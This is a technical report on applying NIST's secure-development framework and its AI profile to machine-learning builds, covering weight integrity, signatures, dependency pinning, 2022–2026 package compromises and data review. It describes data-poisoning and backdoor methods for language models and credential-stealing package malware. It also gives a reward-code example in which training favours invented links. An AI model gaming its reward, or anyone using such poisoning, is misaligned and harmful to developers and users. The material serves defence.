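# Applying the NIST Secure Software Development Framework's artifact review and integrity practices to machine-learning builds

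## The framework, its AI profile and the files a machine-learning build produces

The Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) is a list of practices for producing software with fewer vulnerabilities and for protecting it from tampering. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes it as Special Publication 800-218. Organizations that make software (producers, in NIST's vocabulary) use it to plan their work, and organizations that buy or download software (acquirers) use it to tell suppliers what they expect. In July 2024 NIST added a companion document, SP 800-218A (the AI profile), which extends the practices to the development of AI models.

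A machine-learning model is distributed as a set of files. The largest hold the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Much of the SSDF's advice on integrity applies to these files unchanged, because a cryptographic check for tampering works on any file. The advice on review is harder to apply, because it depends on somebody being able to read what went into a program, and often on a second build from the same inputs giving the same result. Nobody can review weights by reading them, and an exact rebuild is seldom possible.

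### Groups, practices and tasks

Souppaya, Scarfone and Dodson (2022), in *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1*, sort the practices into four groups, each with a two-letter code:

- Prepare the Organization (PO) concerns people, processes and tools: who is responsible for what, which tools developers use, and how the organization protects the machines on which it builds.
- Protect the Software (PS) concerns tampering and unauthorized access, and includes giving acquirers a way to check what they received.
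- Produce Well-Secured Software (PW) runs from design through code review and testing to default settings.
- Respond to Vulnerabilities (RV) concerns flaws that remain after release: finding them, fixing them and tracing their causes.

Each practice has a name, an identifier, a short explanation of why it helps, and one or more tasks, which are the actions themselves. For instance, PS.2 is "Provide a Mechanism for Verifying Software Release Integrity", and its only task, PS.2.1, is for the producer to make integrity verification information available to acquirers. Each task has notional implementation examples (possible ways to carry it out) and references to established security standards.

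*Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), a draft revision, gives three examples for PS.2.1: posting cryptographic hashes on a well-secured website, signing code through an established certificate authority, and periodically reviewing the signing process. A producer may meet the task in other ways instead. NIST's project page, *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF*, updated in April 2026, still lists Version 1.1 as the final text.

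In the SSDF, Souppaya and colleagues describe outcomes and leave the tools and techniques open, so that the practices suit organizations of any size, working in any programming language on any platform. They also expect organizations to be selective. For example, an organization whose software needs no compiler can ignore the practice on configuring one. The SSDF is not a checklist, and the order of its table implies neither sequence nor importance. It does not define terms such as "sensitive data" and "qualified person", so each organization has to supply its own definitions.

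This openness made it possible to extend the framework to machine learning. PS.2.1 does not require the file to be a program, so the task applies to a weight file as well as to an installer. However, an acquirer learns little from a task identifier, because a producer that posts one hash on a web page and a producer that signs every file with a closely guarded key can both report that they carry out PS.2.1.

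### What the AI profile adds

NIST calls the companion document a Community Profile, a baseline of SSDF practices and tasks with additions for a particular use. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) is for organizations that develop models, those that build software on top of models, and those that acquire the resulting systems. The profile covers development, from sourcing data through training, fine-tuning and evaluation to integrating a model into other software. It excludes deployment, operation and most data governance, and addresses only cybersecurity risk.

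The profile contains 20 practices and 48 tasks, most of them word for word from SSDF 1.1. Booth and colleagues attach lettered items to the tasks:

- R marks a recommendation, something the organization should do. PS.1.3.R4 recommends extra protection for weights in proportion to the risk, such as encryption, digital signatures or a rule that no one person can authorize access alone.
- C marks a consideration, something the organization should think about doing. PS.1.1.C1 is to consider preventing all human access to model weights.
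- N marks a note. PW.3.2.N1 concedes that nobody can verify the origin of data in every case, because the origin is not always known.

The profile adds nothing to ten of the 48 tasks, so a developer has only the SSDF for those. It also has no implementation examples yet. Booth and colleagues describe its items as the "what" and mention that NIST may add examples of the "how" in a later version. For now, a model developer must work out how the SSDF's examples, which NIST wrote for ordinary software, apply to a 16 GB file of model weights.

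The profile also assigns each task a priority, with 21 tasks rated High, 22 Medium and 5 Low. Protecting weights and training data from unauthorized changes is High, giving acquirers hashes or signatures is Medium, and archiving a release is Low. PW.6.1 is also Low. Under that task, Booth and colleagues suggest safer serialization, the way a model is written to a file and read back. They offer the priorities as starting points for each organization to revise. A company that loads other people's models has good reason to raise the priority of PW.6.1, because the file format determines whether opening a weight file can run a stranger's code.

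Six tasks are new. Five of them concern data and weights:

- PS.1.2 protects training, testing, fine-tuning and aligning data from unauthorized access and modification. (Aligning data is what a developer uses to steer a model towards the conduct it wants.)
- PS.1.3 gives the same protection to weights and configuration parameters.
- PW.3.1 is to analyze data, before use, for signs of tampering, bias, homogeneity and poisoning. Poisoned data contains examples that somebody planted to change what the model learns.
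- PW.3.2 is to track where all the data came from, and to document which data have no known origin.
- PW.3.3 is to include adversarial samples, inputs made to cause failures, in the training and testing data.

The sixth, PO.5.3, is continuous monitoring of software as it runs in development environments.

The additions address an assumption in SSDF 1.1 that protecting code is enough. Its practice PS.1 protects "all forms of code", which Booth and colleagues widened to "code and data". Changing a data file leaves most programs unchanged, but training data shape the model, so somebody who can edit the examples can alter the model without changing any code. Booth and colleagues call this a blurring of the boundary between system code and system data, and they list it among the challenges specific to AI.

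### Two meanings of "artifact"

Under task PO.3.3, a producer configures its tools to generate artifacts of their support for secure practices. In a footnote, Souppaya and colleagues define an artifact as "a piece of evidence", whereas developers commonly use the word for a file that a build produces, such as a program, a container image or a weight file. The audit trail in an issue tracker is an artifact in the framework's sense. In PO.3.3.N1, Booth and colleagues repeat the framework's definition and add an example for models, attestations (signed statements) about the integrity and origin of training datasets.

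What "review the artifacts" involves depends on which meaning of "artifact" is used. Souppaya and colleagues, who give the phrase as an example for task PO.4.1, mean reading the records that the development workflow generates (scan reports, approvals, requests for exceptions) and deciding whether they meet the organization's security criteria. An engineer who took the word in its everyday sense would open the weight files instead. Both reviewers could report a completed review despite having checked different things.

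NIST's documents do not always use "artifact" in the same sense. In PS.2.1.R1, Booth and colleagues recommend hashes or signatures for a model and its "components, artifacts, and documentation", where "artifacts" more naturally means files. The 2025 draft gives an example of scanning artifacts from suppliers for malicious content, which makes little sense unless the artifacts are files.

The rest of this report uses two plainer terms instead. A *build output* is a file that a build produces, and an *evidence record* is a record showing that somebody followed a practice. The company's weight file is a build output, and the malware scanner's report on it is an evidence record. Evidence records are usually files too, so an intruder can alter them. Souppaya and colleagues therefore include security and retention policies for them among the examples under PO.3.3.

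### An ordinary build and a training build

In an ordinary build, a compiler translates source code written by programmers into a binary, a file of machine instructions. The inputs are the source code, the libraries it uses, and the compiler with its settings. Reviewers can read the source to learn what the program does and point to the line that contains a flaw. They can also check whether a given binary came from that source by compiling the source again and comparing the two files, provided the producer has made the build reproducible, so that identical inputs give identical output. Souppaya and colleagues list reproducible-build technologies among their examples for PO.3.2.

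A training build has more inputs:

- the training code and the libraries beneath it;
- the data, and any existing weights from which training starts;
- the configuration, which holds settings such as how many examples the model sees at each step and how large each adjustment is;
- the random seeds, numbers that fix the sequence of "random" choices a program makes, for example when it shuffles the data;
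- the hardware.

The training program feeds the model a batch of examples, measures the error, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. It repeats this many thousands of times, and the result is the final set of weights.

A reviewer who reads all of the training code will learn how the program adjusted the weights, but not what the weights ended up encoding or how the model will answer a question. Repeating the training is also an unreliable check, because computers round the results of arithmetic and the rounding depends on the order in which a processor adds the numbers. A second run with the same code, data and seeds can therefore end with different weights. This makes a mismatch between two training runs weak evidence of tampering, unlike a mismatch between two runs of a reproducible compilation, which needs an explanation.

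Booth and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that ordinary practices for versioning, lineage and reproducibility suit the source code that defines a model's architecture. The final weights, however, exist only after training and fine-tuning, and at that point organizations are limited in how fully they can track data collection, processing and training. Booth and colleagues advise organizations to follow the practices in full for the parts of a model that allow it, come as close as they can for the rest, and document whatever the practices do not cover. Documenting the gaps takes little effort and is probably more useful to an acquirer than it looks, because without a list of gaps the acquirer cannot tell a complete record from an incomplete one.

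### A release of nine files

Suppose a company downloads a language model with 8 billion parameters, here meaning individual weights. The model is open-weight, so anyone can obtain those weights. The company fine-tunes the model by training it further on a smaller dataset of questions and answers from its own product support, then publishes the result.

At 2 bytes per parameter the weights occupy 8 billion × 2 = 16 billion bytes, or about 16 GB, which the company splits into four files of roughly 4 GB each. Five smaller files go with them:

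- The *configuration* is a short text file with the figures that a loading program needs to arrange the weights, such as the number of layers.
- The *tokenizer* contains the vocabulary and the rules for cutting text into pieces and giving each piece a number, since the model computes only with numbers.
- The *chat template* is a short script that lays out a conversation in the form the model met in training, with markers to show who is speaking.
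- The *custom Python model file* defines the model's layers in code, for architectures that the user's standard library lacks.
- The *adapter* is a small extra set of weights that a user can add for one special task. With 40 million parameters it takes up about 80 MB.

| File | Can a person read it? | Can it run code? | Tasks that cover it most directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (four files) | No | Depends on the serialization format | PS.1.3, PW.6.1, PW.8.2 |
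| Configuration | Yes | Not by itself, but it can name code for the loading program to run | PS.1.3 |
| Tokenizer | Yes, though it is too long to review line by line | Normally not | None by name; PS.1.1.R1 in general terms |
| Chat template | Yes | Yes, in a restricted template language | None by name; PS.1.1, and PW.7 if the company treats it as code |
| Custom Python model file | Yes | Yes, normally with all the rights of the user who loads it | PS.1.1, PW.5.1, PW.7.1, PW.7.2 |
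| Adapter | No | Depends on the serialization format | PS.1.3; PW.4.4 for whoever acquires it |

PS.2.1 applies to all nine files, since Booth and colleagues recommend hashes or signatures for a model and its components alike.

Under the framework, the company is both an acquirer of the original model and a producer for its own users. As an acquirer, it should verify the integrity, provenance and security of what it downloads and test it for malicious content before use (PW.4.4). The model is too small to be a "dual-use foundation model", a term in the profile's title that covers only models with at least tens of billions of parameters. The profile still applies because the definition of generative AI has no minimum size.

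Weights are the hardest file to assign to one of the framework's practices. A person reading one number per second would need about 250 years to get through them and would still have no idea how the model behaves. Yet Booth and colleagues put their recommendation to scan all models for malware and backdoors (planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present) under PW.7, the practice for human-readable code. They also include models under PW.8, the practice for testing executable code, which fits better because a tester can run a model on chosen inputs.

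Elsewhere Booth and colleagues warn that some models are too complex to inspect thoroughly, "potentially allowing for undetectable execution of arbitrary code". The warning treats two dangers with different remedies as one. Code hidden in a weight file can run only if the file format permits it, so a stricter format removes that danger, but no change of format removes behaviour hidden in the values of the weights.

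The small text files need close attention. Changing one line in the configuration can make a loading program run a different Python file. Changing the chat template can add an instruction to every conversation without altering any of the 8 billion weights. Booth and colleagues don't mention the template or the tokenizer, but PS.1.1.R1 covers both because its list of things to store securely ends with any other model elements that need protection. PW.7 can also cover the template, since human-readable code there includes any form of code that an organization deems human-readable. A company that wants its reviewers to read the template should therefore put that in its review policy, because the profile doesn't specifically call for it.

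The Python file is ordinary code and needs ordinary review. Booth and colleagues assume that somebody will evaluate all source code before use, whether a programmer or an AI system wrote it. The adapter also needs checking, because a user who adds a stranger's adapter to the company's weights runs a combination that the company never tested, even if every file the company released is intact. PW.4.4.R1 lists "adaptation layers" among the components that an acquirer should verify.

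Some recommendations need adjusting for a model that anyone can download. PS.1.3.R2 calls for monitoring the confidentiality of weights only for closed models, so after publication the company needs to protect only the weights' integrity. PS.1.1.R4, which recommends permitting only indirect access to weights, can still apply to the company's internal storage but not to the public copy.

Booth and colleagues call for a list of gaps, and this company's list might have three entries. The company does not know what data the original developer used, and it has no record of the original training run. It has tested the fine-tuned weights, but nobody has reviewed them the way its engineers reviewed the Python file.

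### Digests, signatures, provenance and attestations

The integrity practices rely on four concepts from cryptography and record-keeping.

A *digest*, commonly called a "hash", is the short, fixed-length result of running a file through a cryptographic hash function. One widely used function, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, for a file of any size. The digest of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba. "Hello" differs from "hello" by a single bit in standard text encoding, and its digest begins 185f8db3. Changing one bit of one weight in a 4 GB weight file likewise gives a different digest. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 digest, so if an acquirer computes the digest of a downloaded file and it matches the one the company published, the acquirer can treat the two files as identical. This works even though nobody can read the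 weights, because the calculation uses only the file's bytes.

The company can list its nine files and their digests in a *manifest*. But an attacker who can replace a weight file on the download site may also be able to replace the manifest there, so that the new file matches its listed digest. The 2025 draft's examples for PS.3.1 include two remedies: storing the integrity information separately from the release files, or signing it.

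A *digital signature* uses a pair of keys. The company keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. It runs the manifest and the private key through a signing algorithm, and anybody with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this manifest. One signature protects all nine files, because an attacker who alters a weight file also has to alter its digest in the manifest, and cannot sign the altered manifest without the private key. The acquirer still has to know that the public key is the company's. A certificate authority, an organization that checks identities, vouches for the link between a name and a key.

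A valid signature shows who approved a file and that the file has not changed since. It does not show whether the approval was deserved. If somebody had poisoned the support data before training, the company would sign the resulting weights in good faith, and every acquirer's signature check would succeed.

*Provenance* is the record of where a file came from, how it was made and who made it. NIST's definitions differ in scope. Souppaya and colleagues include the history of a component's development, ownership, location and changes, and say it may also cover the people and processes involved. The profile's glossary limits the term to metadata about the origin or source of data. The broader definition suits a model better, because different training runs can produce different weight files from the same data. The provenance of the company's weights might list the original model and the support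 dataset with their digests, the exact version of the training code, the configuration, the seeds, the libraries, the machines, the employee who started the run and the date.

Part of that information will be missing, and a good record should note the gaps. A software bill of materials, which lists the components in a piece of software, is a related record. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance* (2026) describes a new US baseline for its contents. The baseline adds a hash for each component and a distinction between information that is unavailable and information that the author is withholding. The company would need both categories, because it does not know what the original training data were and may prefer not to publish its support records.

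An *attestation* is a signed statement about a file or a process. When the fine-tuning run ends, the company's build system might sign a statement that the file with digest A came from run 17, which started from weights with digest B and used the dataset with digest C. An acquirer can check the signature and then compare A with the digest of the file it received. The signature on the manifest links the nine files to the company's name, and the attestation also links a file to the process that made it. An investigator will want that second link if the dataset later turns out to be poisoned.

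Souppaya and colleagues also use "attest" in a much broader sense. In one of their examples for task PO.1.3, suppliers attest that their software complies with an organization's security requirements. Such a declaration covers a supplier's general conduct and doesn't identify a particular file. The build system's statement is narrower and easier to check, but its reliability depends on the security of the machine that signs it. An intruder who controls that machine can get a valid signature on a false account of run 17.

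## Reviewing code, dependencies and training data before the run

The build system's attestation for run 17 lists what went into the run, but that list is of little use to an acquirer if nobody at the company examined those inputs beforehand. The company's engineers can read the training code they wrote but not all the library code beneath it, so for the libraries they rely mainly on checking that they received the files they meant to install. Training data need both a digest check, to show that the dataset has not changed, and inspection, to show whether the examples in it are any good.

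### Code and configuration

Under PW.7.1 an organization decides whether people will read the code, tools will analyze it, or both. PW.7.2 covers the review itself and the recording and triage of every issue it turns up. Booth and colleagues recommend that review policies include code for AI models "and other related components", without listing the components. For the company's support model the list should have at least four entries:

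- The *training script* loads the starting weights, runs the training loop and saves checkpoints (copies of the weights made along the way). A reviewer checks which files and network addresses it opens, where it writes, and whether it will run code that arrives with a downloaded model.
- The *data pipeline* selects, cleans and mixes the examples. Its mistakes seldom stop a run. If the filter that removes customers' passwords fails on an unusual character and lets the record through, training carries on as usual.
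- *Reward code* matters if the company uses reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose the code awards a point for citing a help page but checks only that the link starts with the company's web address. An invented link also earns the point, so training will make invented links more common.
- The *configuration* sets the values that the other three read when they start.

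The December 2025 draft of SSDF 1.2 gives more detail on review methods. It suggests peer review that considers earlier test results, expert review for backdoors and other malicious content, and static analysis (using a tool to examine code without running it), with a person reviewing the tool's findings. Developers may also review their own work, but only in addition to review by others. These practices apply to training code without changes. Reviewers of reward code also need to look for the easiest way to get a high score, which a security reviewer may not think to do.

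Configuration is the entry that a review policy is most likely to miss. Say the company's dataset has 40,000 question-and-answer pairs, of which employees wrote 38,000 and the other 2,000 come from a public user forum. The pipeline has a setting for how many times to repeat the forum pairs in each pass through the data, and somebody edits one line:

```
forum_repeat: 1     →     forum_repeat: 10
```

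Before the edit, forum pairs make up 2,000 of the 40,000 examples in a pass, or 5%. Afterwards they make up 20,000 of 58,000, or 34%, and all of that text was written by strangers, including any wrong or planted answers. A reviewer who reads only the code will find nothing wrong, because the program has not changed and applies the setting correctly. The dataset's digest still matches because the pipeline repeats the pairs in memory and does not change the file.

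The SSDF only partly covers configuration. PS.1.1 includes "configuration-as-code" among the forms of code to store securely, but PW.7 covers configuration, like the chat template, only if the company's review policy counts it as human-readable code. Reviewers should also check the resolved configuration, which is the full set of values the program will use after combining the file with the library's defaults and any command-line options. Neither an option typed at launch, such as `forum_repeat=10`, nor a library upgrade that changes a default appears in the reviewed file. Comparing the resolved values with those of the last approved run takes a few minutes, as does a dry run that prints how many examples will come from each source.

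### Pinning dependencies by digest

A training script of a few hundred lines may depend on dozens of libraries, which have dependencies of their own. Most Python developers install them with pip from the Python Package Index (PyPI), where anyone can upload packages. If the script's requirements list names a library without specifying a version, pip fetches the newest one, which may change from one day to the next.

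*Pinning* fixes which version of a library is installed. A version pin names a release, such as 1.82.6, and a digest pin adds the SHA-256 digest of the file itself. The developer runs a tool once to choose a version of every library, including the indirect ones, and write their digests to a lock file. At each later installation, pip computes the digest of each file it downloads and refuses to install if it doesn't match the lock file. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) points out that the common command `pip freeze` doesn't create such a lock file, because it records names and versions but no digests.

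Task PW.4.4 is to verify that acquired components meet the organization's requirements throughout their life cycles. In the 2025 draft, Booth and colleagues give examples that include confirming integrity through signatures or other mechanisms, checking for known vulnerabilities, and reviewing libraries for changes of ownership. A digest pin helps confirm integrity but doesn't detect vulnerabilities or ownership changes. It also locks in whatever the developer had at the time, good or bad, so care matters most when somebody updates the pins.

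### The PyTorch nightly compromise of December 2022

Many developers write their training code in PyTorch, which publishes a "nightly" build of its latest development version alongside its stable releases. In 2022 the Linux nightly needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch hosted on its own index. Somebody uploaded a different package to PyPI under the same name, and pip installed that one because, according to PyTorch, PyPI's index took precedence. Anyone who used pip to install the nightly on Linux between 25 and 30 December received the PyPI package. The stable releases were unaffected.

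The package contained a malicious program that ran when a script imported triton, which PyTorch did not do by default. The program collected the machine's name, the user's name and the environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and access keys. It also read the first 1,000 files in the user's home directory and everything in the folder that holds SSH keys (used to log in to other machines), skipping any file of 99,999 bytes or more. That limit would have excluded a 4 GB weight file, but not the training scripts or the keys to the server that stored the weights. The program sent the data out in encrypted DNS queries. Computers use DNS to look up web addresses, so many firewalls let these queries through.

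Reading PyTorch's source code would not have revealed the problem, because the attacker had not changed that code. A version pin might also have failed, since an attacker who copies a package's name can copy its version number. A digest pin would have worked, because the attacker's file could not have had the same digest as the real one. PyTorch removed the affected nightlies, renamed its dependency pytorch-triton and registered a dummy package on PyPI so nobody else could take the new name.

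### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is a Python library for sending requests to models from many providers. A training team might use it to have a larger model write or grade examples. The team might also have it installed without knowing, because agent frameworks and similar tools depend on it.

On 24 March 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. Version 1.82.7 had one altered file, `proxy_server.py`. Version 1.82.8 had the same alteration plus a new file, `litellm_init.pth`. Python reads `.pth` files whenever it starts and can run code in them. (PyTorch users often give weight files the same extension.) Installing 1.82.8 was therefore enough to trigger the code, whereas 1.82.7 did nothing until a program imported the package (Willison, 2026, *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*). The code searched for cloud credentials, SSH keys and database passwords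 and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, starting at 10:39 UTC. PyPI measured 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and received the first user report after 1 hour and 19 minutes. FutureSearch (2026), the company that first reported the attack to PyPI, says 1.82.8 was uploaded at 10:52 UTC. PyPI's figure is the most reliable because PyPI ran the server and imposed the quarantine. LiteLLM itself counts anyone who installed or upgraded through pip before 16:00 UTC as possibly affected.

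Users downloaded the malicious versions of LiteLLM more than 119,000 times, or roughly 780 times a minute. LiteLLM is normally installed about 1,700 times a minute, so PyPI concluded that 40 to 50% of installations were unpinned and took the newest version. The estimate is rough because it assumes an average day's traffic, but the proportion is high for a library that handles access keys.

Several checks would have kept the malicious code out:

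- *A pin to 1.82.6 or earlier*, by version or digest. LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected for this reason: its build used pinned dependencies.
- *A waiting period.* PyPI recommends "dependency cooldowns", settings that make an installer ignore any release younger than, say, three days. PyPI had quarantined these versions within three hours.
- *A comparison of the package with its source.* The attacker appears to have uploaded straight to PyPI, bypassing the project's release process, and the public repository stayed clean. A reviewer reading the code on GitHub would therefore have approved it. A reviewer who unpacked the PyPI file and compared it with the matching commit (a recorded version of the source) would have found a file that didn't belong.

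LiteLLM later audited releases 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with that comparison and a scan for known traces of the attack, and published the digest and commit of each release it had cleared. A team could do the same before adopting any important library, although the work is slow when the package contains compiled code.

A scanner for known vulnerabilities would not have helped that morning, because nobody had reported a vulnerability yet. The company traces the theft of its publishing credentials to Trivy, a security scanner that ran in its build process. Scanners therefore need to be pinned in the same way as the inputs they check.

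### Later attacks on machine-learning packages in 2026

OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026) reproduces the maintainers' notice of the 30 April attack on PyTorch Lightning, a library used to organize training runs. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* (2026) describes how versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 collected developers' credentials and published more infected packages. The version to revert to was 2.6.1.

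Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) describes the attack on LiteLLM of 21 October. The attacker had taken over three engineers' GitHub accounts and used one to alter the release pipeline and start a release, another to approve it, and the third to delete the records. Requiring a second person to approve each release is sound practice, but here the attacker controlled both accounts. The official container image, which had been the safe choice in March, was also malicious this time under tags such as "latest" and "main-stable", which a project can move from one image to another. A user who had pinned the image by digest would have kept the old one.

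On 17 November, attackers also compromised agent-framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that the two malicious versions still used the genuine core package, so the toolkit worked normally while a .pth file stole credentials in the background. A team that tested the upgrade by running its usual programs would have seen no failures. The stolen files included credentials for Hugging Face, a public registry where many people download models. If a stolen token allowed uploads, the thief could replace a company's published weights without touching its training code.

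| Attack | Time on PyPI | Version pin | Digest pin | Three-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, December 2022 | Up to five days | Might fail | Works | Works for the first three days |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 h 32 min | Works | Works | Works |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 1 h 44 min | Works for the package; fails for an image pinned to a movable tag | Works | Works for the package |
| agent-framework, November 2026 | Less than three days | Works | Works | Works |

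The table assumes that the team set its pins before the attack. A lock file created at noon on 24 March would have recorded the digest of a malicious package, and every later check would have accepted that package. Pins and waiting periods therefore work best together. Waiting also delays security fixes, though PyPI notes that two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the wait for security updates. A three-day wait helps only if somebody else notices the attack in that time, which happened in all the 2026 cases with known times but not with torchtriton.

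Eric Paulsen of Coder, a software company, listed further measures for Help Net Security: installing from an internal mirror of approved versions, deleting build environments after each job, using credentials that expire within the hour, and blocking outbound connections to anything not on an approved list. The last measure suits a training run especially well because its packages, starting weights and data can all be in place before it begins, after which it needs little internet access. The block has to cover DNS queries, because the torchtriton program used them to send out stolen data.

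### What a dataset digest shows

In the AI profile, the data counterparts to code and library review are PW.3.1 (analysis before use) and PW.3.2 (provenance). Anyone who cites these identifiers should also name the document, because Booth and colleagues' 2025 draft of SSDF 1.2 lists PW.3.1 and PW.3.2 as old tasks about third-party software that have moved elsewhere. A supplier who reports "PW.3.1 complete" could therefore mean either the data analysis or the unrelated software task.

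Suppose the company's data team reviews the 40,000 pairs on Monday, computes the digest of the file and writes it in the review record. On Thursday, the training script computes the digest again before the run. If the two match, nobody has added, removed or edited any pairs since the review. Booth and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring of data integrity under PS.1.2, and a scheduled comparison of digests is a way to do this that takes little effort.

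However, like a valid signature, the match is not evidence of the quality of Monday's review. It also doesn't show where the pairs came from, or that the training program used all of them in the intended proportions, as the `forum_repeat` example illustrates.

Sorting the pairs differently or compressing the file with a newer tool changes a whole-file digest, even though the content stays the same. When a mismatch reflects a real edit, the digest doesn't show which pair changed. Computing one digest per pair solves both problems. At 32 bytes each, 40,000 digests take up about 1.3 MB, and comparing the old and new lists identifies the altered pairs.

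### Data that change after the review

Publishers of many large image datasets distribute only a list of captions and web addresses, and each developer downloads the images from the original sites. The publisher's review covers what was at those addresses on the day of collection, but a developer who downloads the images two years later may get something else.

Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker can exploit the delay. Some of the listed sites no longer exist, and their domain names are for sale. Whoever buys a name can put any picture at the old addresses, and every developer who later downloads the dataset will collect it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which have about 400 million and 700 million images. For LAION-400M, that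 is 40,000 images. A digest of the published list doesn't protect against this attack, because the pictures can change while the list stays the same.

The publisher of an image dataset can include a digest of every image next to its address. The developer then computes the digest of each downloaded image and discards any image whose digest differs from the published one. At 32 bytes per image, the digests for LAION-400M would take up 12.8 GB, much less than the images. But websites routinely resize and recompress their images, so a developer who requires exact matches will discard many harmless images along with any malicious ones, and more each year as sites change.

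Keeping a snapshot avoids that loss. The developer downloads everything once, reviews the stored copy and trains only from it. Booth and colleagues suggest considering secure storage of training data for future use, and add under RV.3.1 that examining the data afterwards can help find the root cause of a flaw. Storage costs money, and the developer may later have to delete personal or copyrighted material, so keeping a snapshot long-term is not always possible. In those cases, the developer may still be able to keep the per-item digests as a record of what the run used.

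Carlini and colleagues also described an attack that snapshots do not stop. Wikipedia publishes copies of its articles on a predictable schedule, and many developers train on these copies. An attacker who edits an article just before it is copied gets the edit into the snapshot, even if a volunteer reverts it minutes later. Every digest will still match because the stored data were bad from the beginning.

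### How few poisoned documents are enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker needs a nearly constant number of poisoned samples rather than a fixed percentage of the training data, so the attack does not get harder as datasets grow. The study was a collaboration that included Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

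They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began like an ordinary one, continued with a short trigger phrase, and ended in a string of random tokens. This was meant to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and to behave normally otherwise. They measured success by comparing how random the model's output was with and without the trigger.

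The attack was unreliable with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion.

The experiment tested for gibberish, which is easy to produce and measure. It remains unclear whether a similar number of documents could teach a model something more useful to an attacker, such as writing insecure code on cue, or whether the pattern continues in models far larger than 13 billion parameters. The researchers also placed the documents in the training set themselves, whereas a real attacker has to get them through collection and filtering. Still, developers would be unwise to rely on the size of a dataset for protection.

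The numbers are discouraging for human review. If a fraction *p* of the documents is poisoned and a reviewer reads *n* of them at random, the chance of missing every poisoned one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To bring that down to 5%, *n* has to be about 3/*p*. Assuming 1,000 tokens per document, the 260 billion tokens make 260 million documents, and the calculation for that corpus and for the company's dataset runs as follows:

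| What the reviewer samples from | Poisoned items | Share | Items to read for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining corpus, 260 million documents | 250 | 1 in 1,040,000 | About 3.1 million |
| Support dataset, 40,000 pairs | 250 | 1 in 160 | About 480 |
| Support dataset, 40,000 pairs | 50 | 1 in 800 | About 2,400 |
| Forum pairs only, 2,000 pairs | 50 | 1 in 40 | About 120 |

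One person reading a document a minute would need about 26 working years to read 3.1 million documents. Randomly sampling a pretraining corpus can find common faults, such as a broken filter that leaves menus and adverts in one page in ten, but it is very unlikely to find any of 250 planted documents. Two people could read a fine-tuning dataset of 480 pairs in a morning, but this review only helps if they can recognize a poisoned pair. A fluent, slightly wrong answer about a router's settings is much harder to spot than random tokens.

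### Filters and the source of the data

PW.3.1.R2 lists automated methods for checking anything too large to read, including anomaly detection, data filtering and fact-checking. Booth and colleagues leave the choice to the developer and give no error rates. Error rates matter a great deal when poisoned documents are so rare. A filter that caught all 250 poisoned documents and wrongly flagged only one clean document in a thousand would flag about 260,000 documents in the pretraining corpus, more than 99.9% of them clean. That many would overwhelm reviewers, but deleting them all would remove only 0.1% of the corpus, which most developers could spare. For large corpora, it therefore makes sense to delete flagged documents by default and have people look at a sample to see what the filter is removing.

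No real filter catches everything. A filter for improbable text should do well against strings of random tokens but badly against attacks written in normal prose. Removing near-duplicates would catch 250 copies of the same malicious document, but not 250 versions of it written by a language model.

Provenance records narrow the search. The last row of the table needs so few readings because the company knows which 2,000 pairs came from a forum where anybody can post. If the PW.3.2 record notes who could have written to each source and when the company collected it, reviewers can spend most of their time where an outsider could have planted something. The company might read all 2,000 forum pairs, which would take one person about four days, and only sample the 38,000 that employees wrote. It should not skip the employees' pairs, because a support writer's account is no harder to steal than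 that of somebody who releases software.

Data with no known origin belong in the same group as the forum pairs, which the company can either review most closely or leave out. It doesn't have that choice for the data used to train the model it downloaded, because those data have already shaped the 8 billion weights that run 17 starts from. The company can look for their effects only by testing the model.

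## Recording how a model was trained

After the company has reviewed its code, libraries and data, an employee starts run 17, which produces four weight files by the end of the day. Nobody can tell from the files which dataset the run used. Unless the company recorded the run as it happened, it cannot later show that the inputs it reviewed are the ones it used.

### The four tasks behind the record

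Four SSDF tasks cover the record of a training run:

- *PO.5.1* is to separate and protect each development environment. For training, Booth and colleagues recommend giving people and programs only the access they need to pipelines and registries, and continuously monitoring training activity and changes to stored models.
- *PO.3.3* is to have tools generate evidence records automatically. Some records need a person, such as the reason for changing a setting halfway through a run. The 2025 draft therefore includes the example of assigning responsibility for records that tools cannot generate.
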